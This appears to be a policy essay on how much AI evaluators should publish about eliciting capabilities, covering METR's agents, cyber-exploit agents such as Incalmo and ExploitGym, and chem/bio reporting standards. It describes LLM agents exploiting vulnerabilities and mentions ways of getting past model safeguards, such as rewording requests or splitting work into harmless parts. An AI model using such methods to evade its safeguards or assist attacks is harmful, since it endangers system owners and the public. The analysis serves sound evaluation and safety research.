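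Later events give this objection some support. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and OpenAI even used it to prepare gpt-oss for its worst-case tests. Christiano had also predicted that models would benefit increasingly from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and commenters later cited research that suggested this. An agent's visible steps have therefore remained important, but companies have increasingly used training to shape how agents work, whereas Christiano had hoped for designs that people write and can inspect.

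Christiano's calculation assumes there will be time to benefit later, and gives extra weight to days when AI is more powerful but still under control. A commenter objected that the next large advance might itself be catastrophic, in which case an early speed-up would bring the disaster closer without any later benefit. Another reply accepted that early work uses up easy improvements but noted that it also teaches people how to build agents, so they would know how to get more out of a stronger model as soon as one arrived.

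One reader feared that AI companies would compete for the highest score on ARC Evals' tasks, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task. A member of the team answered that reporting how many agents succeeded, without naming them, had a similar effect. Leaving out the names has unusually little downside, because it makes the results less useful for advertising, and policymakers can still see how close current agents are to a dangerous ability.

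Secrecy among safety researchers may also leave them knowing less about the state of the field than the companies they are trying to warn. One commenter observed that the sudden popularity of programs like Auto-GPT had surprised many people who worked on AI safety, even though developers had been discussing such programs openly. ARC Evals offered access on request, which reduced this problem for researchers who knew what to ask for.

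The hardest objection to settle in advance was that an evaluator might discover a large improvement by accident. Christiano's argument covers small advances that are hard to separate from the results, but it is little help to a team whose routine work on a scaffold doubles an agent's success rate. Before publishing, such a team would have to judge whether others were about to find the same thing.

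### From redactions to baseline agents

ARC Evals had said it might release the missing material once the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis justified it. In March 2024 ARC Evals, by then renamed METR, published its guidelines for elicitation along with some baseline agents. The agents gave evaluators a common starting point, so they didn't have to build their own scaffold first. METR expected AI companies to have significantly better agents already, with more advanced browsing, better use of images and better ways of managing long tasks. If so, the leading companies could learn little from the baseline agents. The agents would have been more useful to small research groups, and possibly to attackers without the skill to build their own.

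The guidelines also contain a long list of ways agents fail. An agent may give up with most of its budget unspent, try to use a tool that does not exist, or do arithmetic itself when it could write a short program. ARC Evals had cut similar information from its report seven months earlier, although that information was about the four agents in the study, while the guidelines cover agents in general. A competing developer could use the list to find things to fix, but evaluators need it to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a fault in the test.

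METR's procedure calls for evaluators to read the transcript of every test run in which the agent scored below the maximum and describe why it failed. An outside reviewer needs the transcripts to check these explanations, and otherwise has to take the evaluators' word that a failure was real and that nobody could easily have corrected it. The guidelines do not require companies to publish the transcripts, so a company could follow the procedure by showing them only to a trusted reviewer, as OpenAI later did when METR examined its gpt-oss method.

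METR also asks evaluators to develop their agent on one set of tasks and score it on another. In 2023, the team improved its scaffold using tasks that overlapped with the ones it reported results on, and acknowledged that this might have made the agents look better than they were. Separating the two sets also lets an evaluator publish the practice tasks and transcripts of attempts at them, so that readers can judge the agent, while keeping the scored tasks out of future models' training data.

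The change in practice does not prove that the 2023 redactions were a mistake. By 2024 an outsider had already built a similar agent, and METR believed that companies had better ones, so publishing the baseline agents and the list of failures was probably less risky than publishing similar material would have been in August 2023. There is also no good evidence that the redactions achieved much. The team had improved its scaffold mostly by fixing bugs and adding general advice, and a developer working on agents every day would probably have made many of the same changes anyway.

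### The charge that evaluators improve agents in public

Criticism of METR continued after it became more open. In an online discussion after GPT-5's release in August 2025, a critic argued that evaluators of AI agents who put too little effort into their scaffolds underestimate the models and give people false confidence, while those who put in enough effort are publicly doing competitive work on improving agents. The critic cited commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor as evidence of how much a good scaffold can add.

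Others in the discussion thought that this exaggerated what a scaffold does. One reported that a Claude model with only a basic command-line tool solved 67% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, not far below the 74% cited for comparison. The same person said that METR had worked hard on its own agents and had outperformed many commercial scaffolds on its own tests, but had gained less from this work than it would have by waiting six months for AI companies to train better models. If that is right, an evaluator's published scaffold gives a rival very little, because the rival's own training soon matters more.

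This reply is convincing for programming, where companies have spent heavily on training and tools, but weaker for work that has received less attention. Another participant believed that agents running a simulated vending business, or using a computer through its screen, made many mistakes that better scaffolds and training could prevent. In areas like these, an evaluator might find an improvement that companies had not yet looked for. The same would be true of a harmful skill with no commercial use, though an attacker would have more reason than a company to adopt the improvement.

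Doing the work and publishing it are also separate decisions, contrary to the critic's dilemma. An evaluator can build the strongest agent possible, report the score and release only a simpler baseline. METR's 2024 guidelines allow for this, since METR asks for the best available agent in an evaluation but provides only basic ones. Outsiders then learn what the model can do without receiving the most advanced scaffold, but they cannot check the best result. This arrangement therefore works only if an independent reviewer can see what the evaluator withheld.

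Withholding the scaffold may also fail to address the larger source of acceleration. In a separate discussion about testing whether AI systems can do scientific research, one researcher was reluctant to improve scaffolds and especially to publish the improvements. Another replied that a good benchmark, or news that a model had done well on one, would advance AI much more than a simple scaffold. Developers can use a difficult benchmark to measure their progress and high scores to identify approaches worth copying.

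If this is right, ARC Evals' first report withheld the less important part. It published the tasks in full but not the agents, which an outsider could largely match with a laptop and GPT-4. But an evaluator that kept its tasks and scores secret would be of little use to governments or the public. The person who made the argument was unsure whether difficult benchmarks do more good or harm, since they help developers improve models and help everyone else anticipate those improvements.

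## Cyber agents: withheld prompts, disputed results and later public scaffolds

The agents ARC Evals tested in 2023 struggled to finish a phishing attempt. In April 2024, another team reported that a simple agent built on GPT-4 could break into real software if it had a public description of the flaw. The team kept the agent's prompts private at OpenAI's request, and a security researcher soon objected that nobody could tell what the experiment had measured. Later projects published much more about their agents. By 2026, researchers were getting strong results with ordinary coding tools, and permission to use the best models without their safeguards was harder to obtain.

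### Fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied security flaws that are public but that some users have not yet patched. They took 14 from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue, and one from an academic paper. The team could rebuild and attack the affected software in isolation for all 15. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

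Given the published description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%). It identified the right flaw in a third of cases but could rarely exploit it.

The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt worked 40% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can cheaply try again. Fang and colleagues put the average cost at $3.52 per run, or $8.80 per success, compared with a rough estimate of $25 for a human expert's time.

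They also reported that two open-source vulnerability scanners scored zero, but this comparison means little. The team could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and unlike the agent, the scanners cannot carry out an attack on their own.

The paper names the off-the-shelf framework behind the agent, lists the kinds of tools it could use, such as a web browser and web search, and reports that the program was 91 lines long. It gives the prompt's length and general character but withholds the text, which the authors offered to share on request. They had shown OpenAI their findings before publication, and OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompts publicly. The authors added that withholding such details was common practice in machine learning and security.

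On the five-level scale of disclosure, this is most of a recipe. A competent programmer could have built something similar from the description, as an outsider had done with ARC Evals' agents a few months earlier. It is unclear how much the missing prompt mattered, but Fang and colleagues seem to have thought that prompts matter a great deal. They noted that an agent tested by Phuong and colleagues at about the same time had done much worse than theirs, complained that the details of that agent were not public, and guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference. If they were right, the prompt they withheld was the part of their method most useful to an attacker and the part other scientists would most need to explain the result.

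Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt but were more open about how to improve the agent. They suggested that a separate planning step and helper agents would probably raise its success rate. The same group then built a team of agents that attacked flaws that had no published description, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*. ARC Evals had withheld its discussion of weaknesses partly to avoid giving developers this kind of help. Publishing the suggestions but not the prompt makes sense if the main worry is a criminal who wants a working tool today.

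### Rohlf's objection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf had disputed an earlier paper from the same group in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. On 21 April 2024 he published a detailed criticism of this one, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He pointed out that the agent could search the web and that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws (not necessarily the same 11 that postdate GPT-4's training data). Most were a few lines long, and the official database entries linked to them. He concluded that the agent had probably found existing exploits and run them, which is useful automation but much less than working out an attack from a description.

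In his own small experiment, Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the published description of one flaw. It failed to produce an exploit because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This was a single informal attempt without the agent's tools, so it shows only that the description alone was not enough in that case.

Neither side's evidence settles the question. Testing the agent on flaws that became public after its training data ended rules out memory as the main explanation, but not web search. The low score without descriptions is consistent with both reasoning and web search, since an agent that does not know which flaw it is looking for can neither reason about it nor look it up. Giving the agent the descriptions but no web search would have been an informative test, but the paper reports no such run. Rohlf complained that the authors had released none of their prompts,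 code or model outputs, so he could not check what the agent had done.

The missing outputs mattered most to this dispute, because the prompt alone would not show which web pages the agent had opened. A short table of the runs in which it found an existing exploit would have answered much of the criticism without giving attackers anything the public database did not already link to. According to the paper, OpenAI's request covered only the prompts.

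Rohlf also argued that the secrecy was pointless. He said that releasing the material would have put nobody at risk, that defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools, and that hiding information mainly hurts defenders. He offered no evidence about what attackers had. His doubts about the agent's abilities do support his case against secrecy, because an agent that only finds and runs short public exploits would give attackers little help. If the agent was as capable as Fang and colleagues claimed, they had a better reason for caution. Readers therefore could not judge whether the secrecy was justified without seeing some of the withheld material.

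People kept citing the 87% figure without these qualifications. The Stack reported Rohlf's objections alongside one entrepreneur's prediction that sophisticated hackers would soon favour language models. Two later surveys, *Agentic AI Security* (2025) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), repeat the figure in their summaries of the study without mentioning the five attempts or the public exploits. The 2026 survey also describes the open-source scanners as commercial. People cited the headline result even though the details were withheld, and withholding them made the result harder to correct.

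### Project Naptime

In June 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described an agent framework called Project Naptime. Shah and colleagues cite its twentyfold improvement as evidence for thorough elicitation. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought that Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark made language models look worse than they were. The model was given an entire program and had to answer immediately, without a chance to reason or test an idea. Naptime let the model write out its reasoning, use some of a human researcher's tools, and make several separate attempts that a program checked automatically.

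In one test category, the best score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00. Repeated attempts explain some of the gain, but not most of it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with Meta's original prompt and 20 attempts, but 0.71 with Naptime and a single attempt.

The result in a second category, where the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, was less reliable. While reviewing the results, Glazunov and Brand found that some of the test programs had an unintended and much easier solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Without Naptime, the model scored 0.32 on the corrected tests when given 20 attempts, so the framework still helped, but by much less than the original figures suggested.

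Adding one sentence to the prompt to state the goal more clearly raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 in the first category. This makes it more plausible that a prompt could explain a large difference between two agents, as Fang and colleagues had guessed. But most people would think of that sentence after reading a few failed attempts, so a prompt that has a large effect can still be easy to rediscover.

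Glazunov and Brand published their design principles, the purpose of each tool, scores for different numbers of attempts and a full log of one solved challenge. They did not announce a code release in the main text of their post. An experienced developer could have built a similar framework from this account, but a novice would have struggled. They also reran Meta's original test, which lets readers separate the effect of the agent from that of extra attempts. This extra evidence made their results much easier to believe than those of Fang and colleagues, who also released no code.

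The risk from the post was probably small. The test programs were short and artificial, and the authors thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, later found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite early enough for its developers to fix it before release, as Willison describes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. Google could have gained that benefit by building the agent without publishing anything, but publishing taught other evaluators how badly a restrictive test could understate a model's capabilities.

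### Incalmo and the release of a full toolkit

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic went further and released all their code for *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). They studied whether language models could attack a whole network, moving from machine to machine until they reached something valuable. Existing agents mostly could not, because they pursued irrelevant tasks or got the commands wrong. With Incalmo, the model chooses among a few broad tasks and conventional software carries out the chosen one.

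The team tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, counting a network as a success if the agent reached at least one valuable machine or file in any of five attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4 doing the planning, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, while the best earlier system with the same model succeeded on 3. Incalmo obtained everything of value on only 9. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

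Other accounts give different numbers because they describe an earlier version of the study. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) covers that version, which had a different title and only 10 networks. According to Anthropic's June 2025 summary, models using Incalmo fully compromised 5 of the 10 networks and partly compromised 4 others, but failed almost completely without it.

The experiments also show that much of the expertise was in the code. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on 9 of 10 networks, while larger models without it succeeded on 2. When the team left the models with only narrower tasks in place of the broad ones, none of ten models succeeded on any network. When a model had to carry out every task itself, without the conventional software, it failed on all three networks the team tried. An attacker who downloads Incalmo gets skills that the models of the time lacked and that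 the attacker may lack too, which is far more than Fang and colleagues' withheld prompt could have supplied.

Singer and colleagues discuss this risk at length. They argue that security tools with both good and bad uses have tended to help defenders more, that attackers were already using language models, and that companies need a cheaper way to test their networks than hiring a team of experts. They told the leading model providers about the results in advance so that the providers could add safeguards. Their first argument relies on the record of earlier tools, which may not hold for a tool that automates most of the work for an unskilled user.

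The toolkit's limits are a better reason to think the release was acceptable. It used only known flaws, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of the tools for these particular scenarios, so an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. Building them requires skill, although Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo so that others could extend it.

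The team could not test OpenAI's o-series models or GPT-5 because safeguards on OpenAI's public service blocked the attacks. The paper does not say whether these safeguards were related to the advance warning. A company that hosts a model can make a public scaffold useless with that model, at least until someone gets past the safeguards. Several other leading models at the time ran Incalmo without this obstacle.

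### Whether newer models still need the toolkit

By January 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its newer models, succeeded on "a minority of the networks" with standard tools instead of the custom toolkit (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). One of these was a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. The model recognised the known flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up, so web search cannot explain the result as it might have in 2024.

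The improvement was uneven. In a more detailed comparison, Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts on the Equifax simulation, which Claude Sonnet 3.5 could not complete without Incalmo. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks tested.

If the researchers had kept Incalmo private, an attacker using Sonnet 4.5 about a year after their first paper could still have attacked some networks successfully without it, though not most, and not reliably. Secrecy would have delayed attackers, but how long would have depended on the target's difficulty. A scaffold that makes up for a model's weaknesses adds less as those weaknesses disappear, even if the model and scaffold together become more dangerous. FAR.AI's code for removing refusals, by contrast, may become more dangerous as models improve.

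### ExploitGym and ordinary coding agents

In May 2026, academics published a much larger test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), with model access and feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ExploitGym* contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received a description of a flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to write an attack that ran code without permission. An attack counted only if it used the intended flaw.

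The researchers paired the models with coding agents that AI companies already offer to software developers, rather than building a special scaffold. The final column below shows how many of the successful tasks an agent could still complete with standard defences switched on.

| Model | Coding agent | Successes without standard defences | Successes on the same tasks with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
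| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 0 |

Four of the models used Claude Code, and their totals ranged from 4 to 157. The scaffold was largely the same, so most of the difference must come from the models. Mythos Preview had some extra instructions, but these are unlikely to account for its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6. In this test, an attacker would have gained far more from access to Mythos Preview than from knowing how the researchers set up the agent.

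The totals probably understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt per task and no specialised security tools, although extra attempts and such tools had made a large difference in the Naptime experiments. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and a determined attacker would at least have told them to keep going. Given six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits without reaching a clear plateau. It and GPT-5.5 also broke into many targets through flaws other than the intended one, and the table does not count those successes.

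The figure of 157 successes may be slightly too high. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the two models tested in collaboration with Anthropic, only a Claude agent judged whether an exploit used the intended flaw. In a check against human judgements, the agent was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both errors credited an exploit that should not have counted. Mythos Preview's general ability is not in question, because it ran code without permission in 226 tasks by one route or another.

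A study from RAND, a policy research organisation, also suggests that special scaffolds matter less than they used to. An earlier RAND experiment found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant help with hacking challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools* reports that some criminals had already used Claude Code for large-scale extortion.

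### Restricting the model instead of the scaffold

Wang and colleagues name the coding agents, the model versions and the main settings, and explain how they built the tests. Readers still cannot repeat the most striking results, because those required special access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that switches off some safeguards for approved security researchers. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards of released models.

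The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 without special access, leaving OpenAI's usual filters on. Using the same public coding agent, the model produced no exploits, compared with 120 when the filters were off. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and in the rest the agent never got beyond looking around. The filters therefore made more difference to an attacker than any omission from the paper could have.

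The researchers used only their default prompts and did not try to get past the filters, so the figure of zero does not apply to a motivated attacker. Such an attacker would try other wordings or divide the work into parts that each look harmless.

Restricting the model has other advantages over withholding a scaffold. It applies to every scaffold, including those attackers write themselves, and it lets researchers publish more. If an agent is dangerous only with a model that few people can use without safeguards, describing the agent does much less harm and lets readers check whether the evaluators tested the model fairly. Fang and colleagues did not have this option in 2024, when anyone with an OpenAI account could use GPT-4 and a public prompt might have worked for all of them.

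Restrictions on access also hinder security workers outside the programmes. Wang and colleagues note that defenders use working exploits to judge how serious a flaw is and which to fix first, and a filter that blocks every exploit blocks theirs too. Large firms are more likely to be admitted to the programmes. CyberScoop reports that Palo Alto Networks, a major security company, tested Mythos Preview as a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a specialised version of GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programme. A small hospital's only technician may need such help more but be less likely to get it.

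The protection also lasts only while the restricted models are clearly ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can use freely. The open-weight GLM-5.1 produced only 4 exploits in the ExploitGym test, but a later open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview will run with any public scaffold. The lead may not last long if progress continues at the recent pace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

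Independent checking also becomes harder, because the companies decide who may test their models without safeguards. AISI's results show that outside testing can still work. CyberScoop reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had previously solved in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, but the figures come from a government body rather than the companies selling the models. A university group without approval can install the same coding agent that Wang and colleagues used, but if its requests to GPT-5.5 are blocked at the first step, it cannot check whether 120 exploits was a fair count.

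## Chemical and biological evaluations: how much reports should say about elicitation

Researchers can test a hacking agent by running its attack against a copy of real software. For chemical and biological weapons, they have to rely on proxy tasks and often keep the questions private, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests. Outsiders depend instead on the developer's model report, or system card, which describes how the company tested a new model. People who write and read these reports disagree about how much the reports should reveal about elicitation.

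*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, three of which concern elicitation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. The points measure only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn full marks by honestly describing a poor evaluation.

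### What STREAM requires

One elicitation criterion covers which versions of the model the company tested. Another covers the safeguards that were active during the test and any attempts to get around them. For full credit, the company must also describe how much effort it put into those attempts, for example in hours, or explain why it made none. It can leave out details that would help attackers defeat the safeguards if it shares those details with at least one outside body.

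The remaining criterion covers techniques for drawing out the model's abilities, and it comes closest to requiring a company to publish a working method.

| Part of the elicitation | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief account of how the evaluators prompted the model | How they designed the prompts, with examples if possible |
| Scaffold and tools | Whether they used any; for an agent, an outline of both | A list of the tools and a description of the scaffold |
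| Fine-tuning | A description of any fine-tuning | A description of the dataset |
| Attempts and limits | How they generated answers, such as taking the best of five | The maximum time or length allowed, and the settings that control how the model chooses its words |

The checklist at the end of the standard is more lenient about fine-tuning than the main text, which the table follows. For the minimum, the checklist requires only a statement that the evaluators used fine-tuning, and for full credit it accepts a description of the methods in place of the dataset. A company that wrote only "custom fine-tuning was used" would meet the minimum. Yet McCaslin and colleagues, citing Adler, use almost the same phrase as an example of a statement that tells readers too little.

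They want readers to be able to judge whether the evaluators followed good practice and did roughly what a realistic attacker could do. They cite 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, could raise its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

In the standard's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, well below the human experts' average of 62%. With more scaffolding, higher computing limits and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A reader who saw only the lower score would think the model was clearly worse than an expert.

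### One evaluation reported three ways

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can find mistakes in written procedures for harmless biology experiments. The model scores 45%, while biologists average 60%. The company concludes that the model is less useful than an expert and needs no extra safeguards.

In the shortest version of its report, the company writes that "custom fine-tuning was used". Readers cannot tell whether the training took an afternoon or two months, or whether the data had anything to do with laboratory work. These details matter because badly chosen training can even lower a model's score. An attacker learns only that the company thought fine-tuning was worth trying, which is already widely known.

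To meet STREAM's minimum, the company writes that it asked the model to reason before answering, allowed one attempt per question, let it search the web, used no scaffold, and fine-tuned it on worked examples of laboratory troubleshooting. A biosecurity specialist reading this might object that an attacker would ask the same question many times, and an outside team with access to the model could test whether repeated attempts improve the results. But nobody outside the company can judge whether the training examples were good. The description also gives an attacker a list of techniques, though an experienced user would try most of them anyway.

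For full credit, the company adds an example prompt and explains how it developed that prompt. It also names the tools, gives the limits and settings, and describes the training data, including its sources. Readers can then check whether the limits cut the model off too early and whether a specialist would consider the training material relevant. They can also ask whether some training examples resembled the test questions closely enough to inflate the score.

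The description of the data is probably also the part an attacker would want most. Choosing the material takes expertise that a novice lacks, as with OpenAI's private biology data for gpt-oss, and a good description supplies some of that expertise. The attacker would still have to obtain the material and find a model to train on it. An example prompt or a time limit saves much less effort, because anyone can find a workable one by trial and error. This version comes close to a recipe on the five-level scale of disclosure, but it includes no artifact, because STREAM requires a description of the dataset and not the dataset itself.

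The checklist for this criterion does not require the company to report its total elicitation effort, but STREAM's model answer includes it: six full-time researchers for eight weeks, 120 hours from specialists in attacking models and 40 hours from outside experts. A reader of the invented biology report would learn more from figures like these than from the sampling settings. An attacker would learn roughly how much work elicitation takes, but not how to do it. The company could also report whether the score was still rising when it stopped, which would help readers judge how much higher a more persistent team might score.

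### The Frontier Model Forum's more cautious tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop advanced AI models, recommends publishing less about elicitation than STREAM does. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what companies should publish, what they should share only within trusted networks, and what they should keep private.

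Companies can publish the general design of a test, the models they tested and an example question with hazardous details removed. They should share details of scaffolding and fine-tuning, which the Forum calls "model enhancements", only within trusted networks of government agencies, researchers, vendors and other AI developers. They should keep the specific data used to make a model better at biology tests private, though they may share it with a government agency where appropriate.

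If the company in the invented example followed these tiers, it could publish little more than the shortest version of its report. The full version would conflict with the Forum's advice if it described the training data in enough detail for someone else to assemble it. A general description, such as "worked examples of laboratory troubleshooting", might be acceptable under both.

The Forum acknowledges that its members and advisers disagreed on this point. Many experts wanted companies to publish their model enhancements, but there was not enough consensus to put them in the public tier. In a footnote, the Forum suggests that companies might publish the number of hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. However, its table lists even "high-level model enhancements" under trusted networks. A company could therefore cite the document to justify either publishing an outline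 or withholding it.

The Forum also gives commercial secrecy as a reason to keep training data private. This may be reasonable, but it is separate from preventing misuse.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by an international network of government evaluators, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. But it advises evaluators not to publish any part of their procedure that could help someone misuse a model, and to send methods for defeating safeguards to developers or trusted public bodies. It still recommends publishing a general description of the test, as long as readers cannot infer the technique from it.

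*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competitors may benefit from sharing information about risk evaluations, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety. It also says evaluators should keep test materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests. Developers are less likely to game a test if they have a description of the scaffold than if they have the questions, so this concern is a better reason to withhold test questions than to withhold elicitation methods.

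Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, express more concern about scaffolds. They list scaffolding methods, along with information about specific pathogens and weaknesses in safeguards, as hazardous details that evaluation transcripts might reveal. A company shows these transcripts in confidence to outside evaluators, who could still cause harm by misusing or leaking them. Charnock and colleagues propose removing sensitive details that are not central to the results, sharing the riskiest reports only with evaluators who have strong security, or using nondisclosure agreements.

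They do not explain why a scaffold belongs in the same list as a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues, whom they cite for this warning, give narrower examples of information hazards: detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A scaffold that gives a model a calculator and a public database of papers is far less sensitive than any of these, but one that contains an expert's plan for a dangerous procedure could be just as sensitive. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the scaffold contains.

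### Why a low score calls for more detail

According to the Forum, some experts believe that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may have good reason to publish only the overall level of risk. Treating the two cases differently would resolve part of the disagreement.

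This makes sense because weak elicitation matters more when the score is low. If the invented biology model scored 75%, weak elicitation would only mean that its true ability was higher, and the company would need safeguards either way. Readers would have less need to know how the company got that score, while an attacker would have more reason to copy the method. At 45%, the company's case for doing without safeguards depends on having tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and its method is less useful to an attacker because it did not produce an expert-level model.

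The argument is weaker for scores just below a threshold. If the model scored 58%, an attacker might need only a small improvement, and the published method would be a good starting point. A company could deal with this problem by publishing more detail when the score is far below the threshold and relying on outside reviewers when it is close. That would not solve a second problem, which is that a method that achieves little on one model may work on a stronger model a year later, as FAR.AI's removal code might.

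Deciding how much to publish is harder for open-weight models. McCaslin and colleagues consider elicitation details particularly important for these models because outsiders are likely to keep improving them after release. But outsiders can also apply a published method directly to the weights. The Forum suggests that companies might share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months. Neither a fix nor a delay protects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

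### Independent bodies that vouch for the details

As a compromise, STREAM allows third-party attestation, in which a company leaves a sensitive detail out of its public report and gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The company says in the report that it has done this, and the independent body provides a statement about what it saw. Anyone grading the report then treats the detail as if it were included.

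In the biology example, the company could publish the minimum along with the hours it spent, and give a government institute the prompts and the training data. The institute might then write that it had examined both, found no test questions in the training data, and believed a well-funded team could raise the score by a few points but probably not to 60%. Readers would learn nearly everything the full version could have shown them, without the description of the data becoming available to attackers.

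A statement that the company had "shared its methods" with the institute would be much less useful. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the outside body vouch for the rigour of the elicitation, which requires it to judge the work. A good statement would also include what the reviewers could not see and where they disagreed with the company, as METR largely did after reviewing OpenAI's gpt-oss tests.

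STREAM lets companies use attestation for trade secrets as well as for dangerous information. This makes companies more likely to adopt the standard, but it also lets them withhold a harmless detail because it is commercially valuable. Readers could judge the omission better if the company said whether it was protecting a trade secret or withholding dangerous information.

The reviewers also need enough time and access to judge the elicitation. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Reading about another team's elicitation takes less time than testing a model from scratch, but reviewers who cannot rerun any of the tests can judge only whether the account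 is plausible.

Charnock and colleagues describe different levels of information that a company could give reviewers, from brief assertions about the company's own tests, sometimes just yes or no, to full internal evaluation reports and transcripts. As an example of the lowest level, they cite OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This may have helped METR interpret its own work, but it was not independent attestation, because OpenAI was vouching for results that METR had not seen.

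The Forum's private tier allows disclosure of the most sensitive training data to relevant government agencies but advises against sharing it even within trusted networks. A company that followed this advice could ask a government institute for an attestation about its data, but probably not a non-profit, so it might have no available reviewer in a country without a capable institute.

### What the European AI Office receives

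The European Commission's Code of Practice gives companies another way to disclose their methods without publishing them. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations. The Future of Life Institute lists the Code's examples, which largely match the items in STREAM: prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and the amount of computing a model uses to answer. The elicitation must match what potential misusers could do and suit the ways people are expected to use the model.

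A company must then give the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before it puts the model on the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, this report details how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It goes to the regulator and is separate from the model report that a company publishes.

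Companies can meet the Code's reproducibility requirement by confidentially giving the AI Office adequate detail about their elicitation. What counts as adequate is debatable, but a regulator trying to reproduce a result would need much more than a statement that the company used custom fine-tuning.

The Code generally requires state-of-the-art methods, but a company can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out systemic risk. For example, a small model that failed an easy biology test even with generous help might not need months of specialist fine-tuning. The exception would be harder to justify for a model close to expert level, because weak elicitation could explain a low score.

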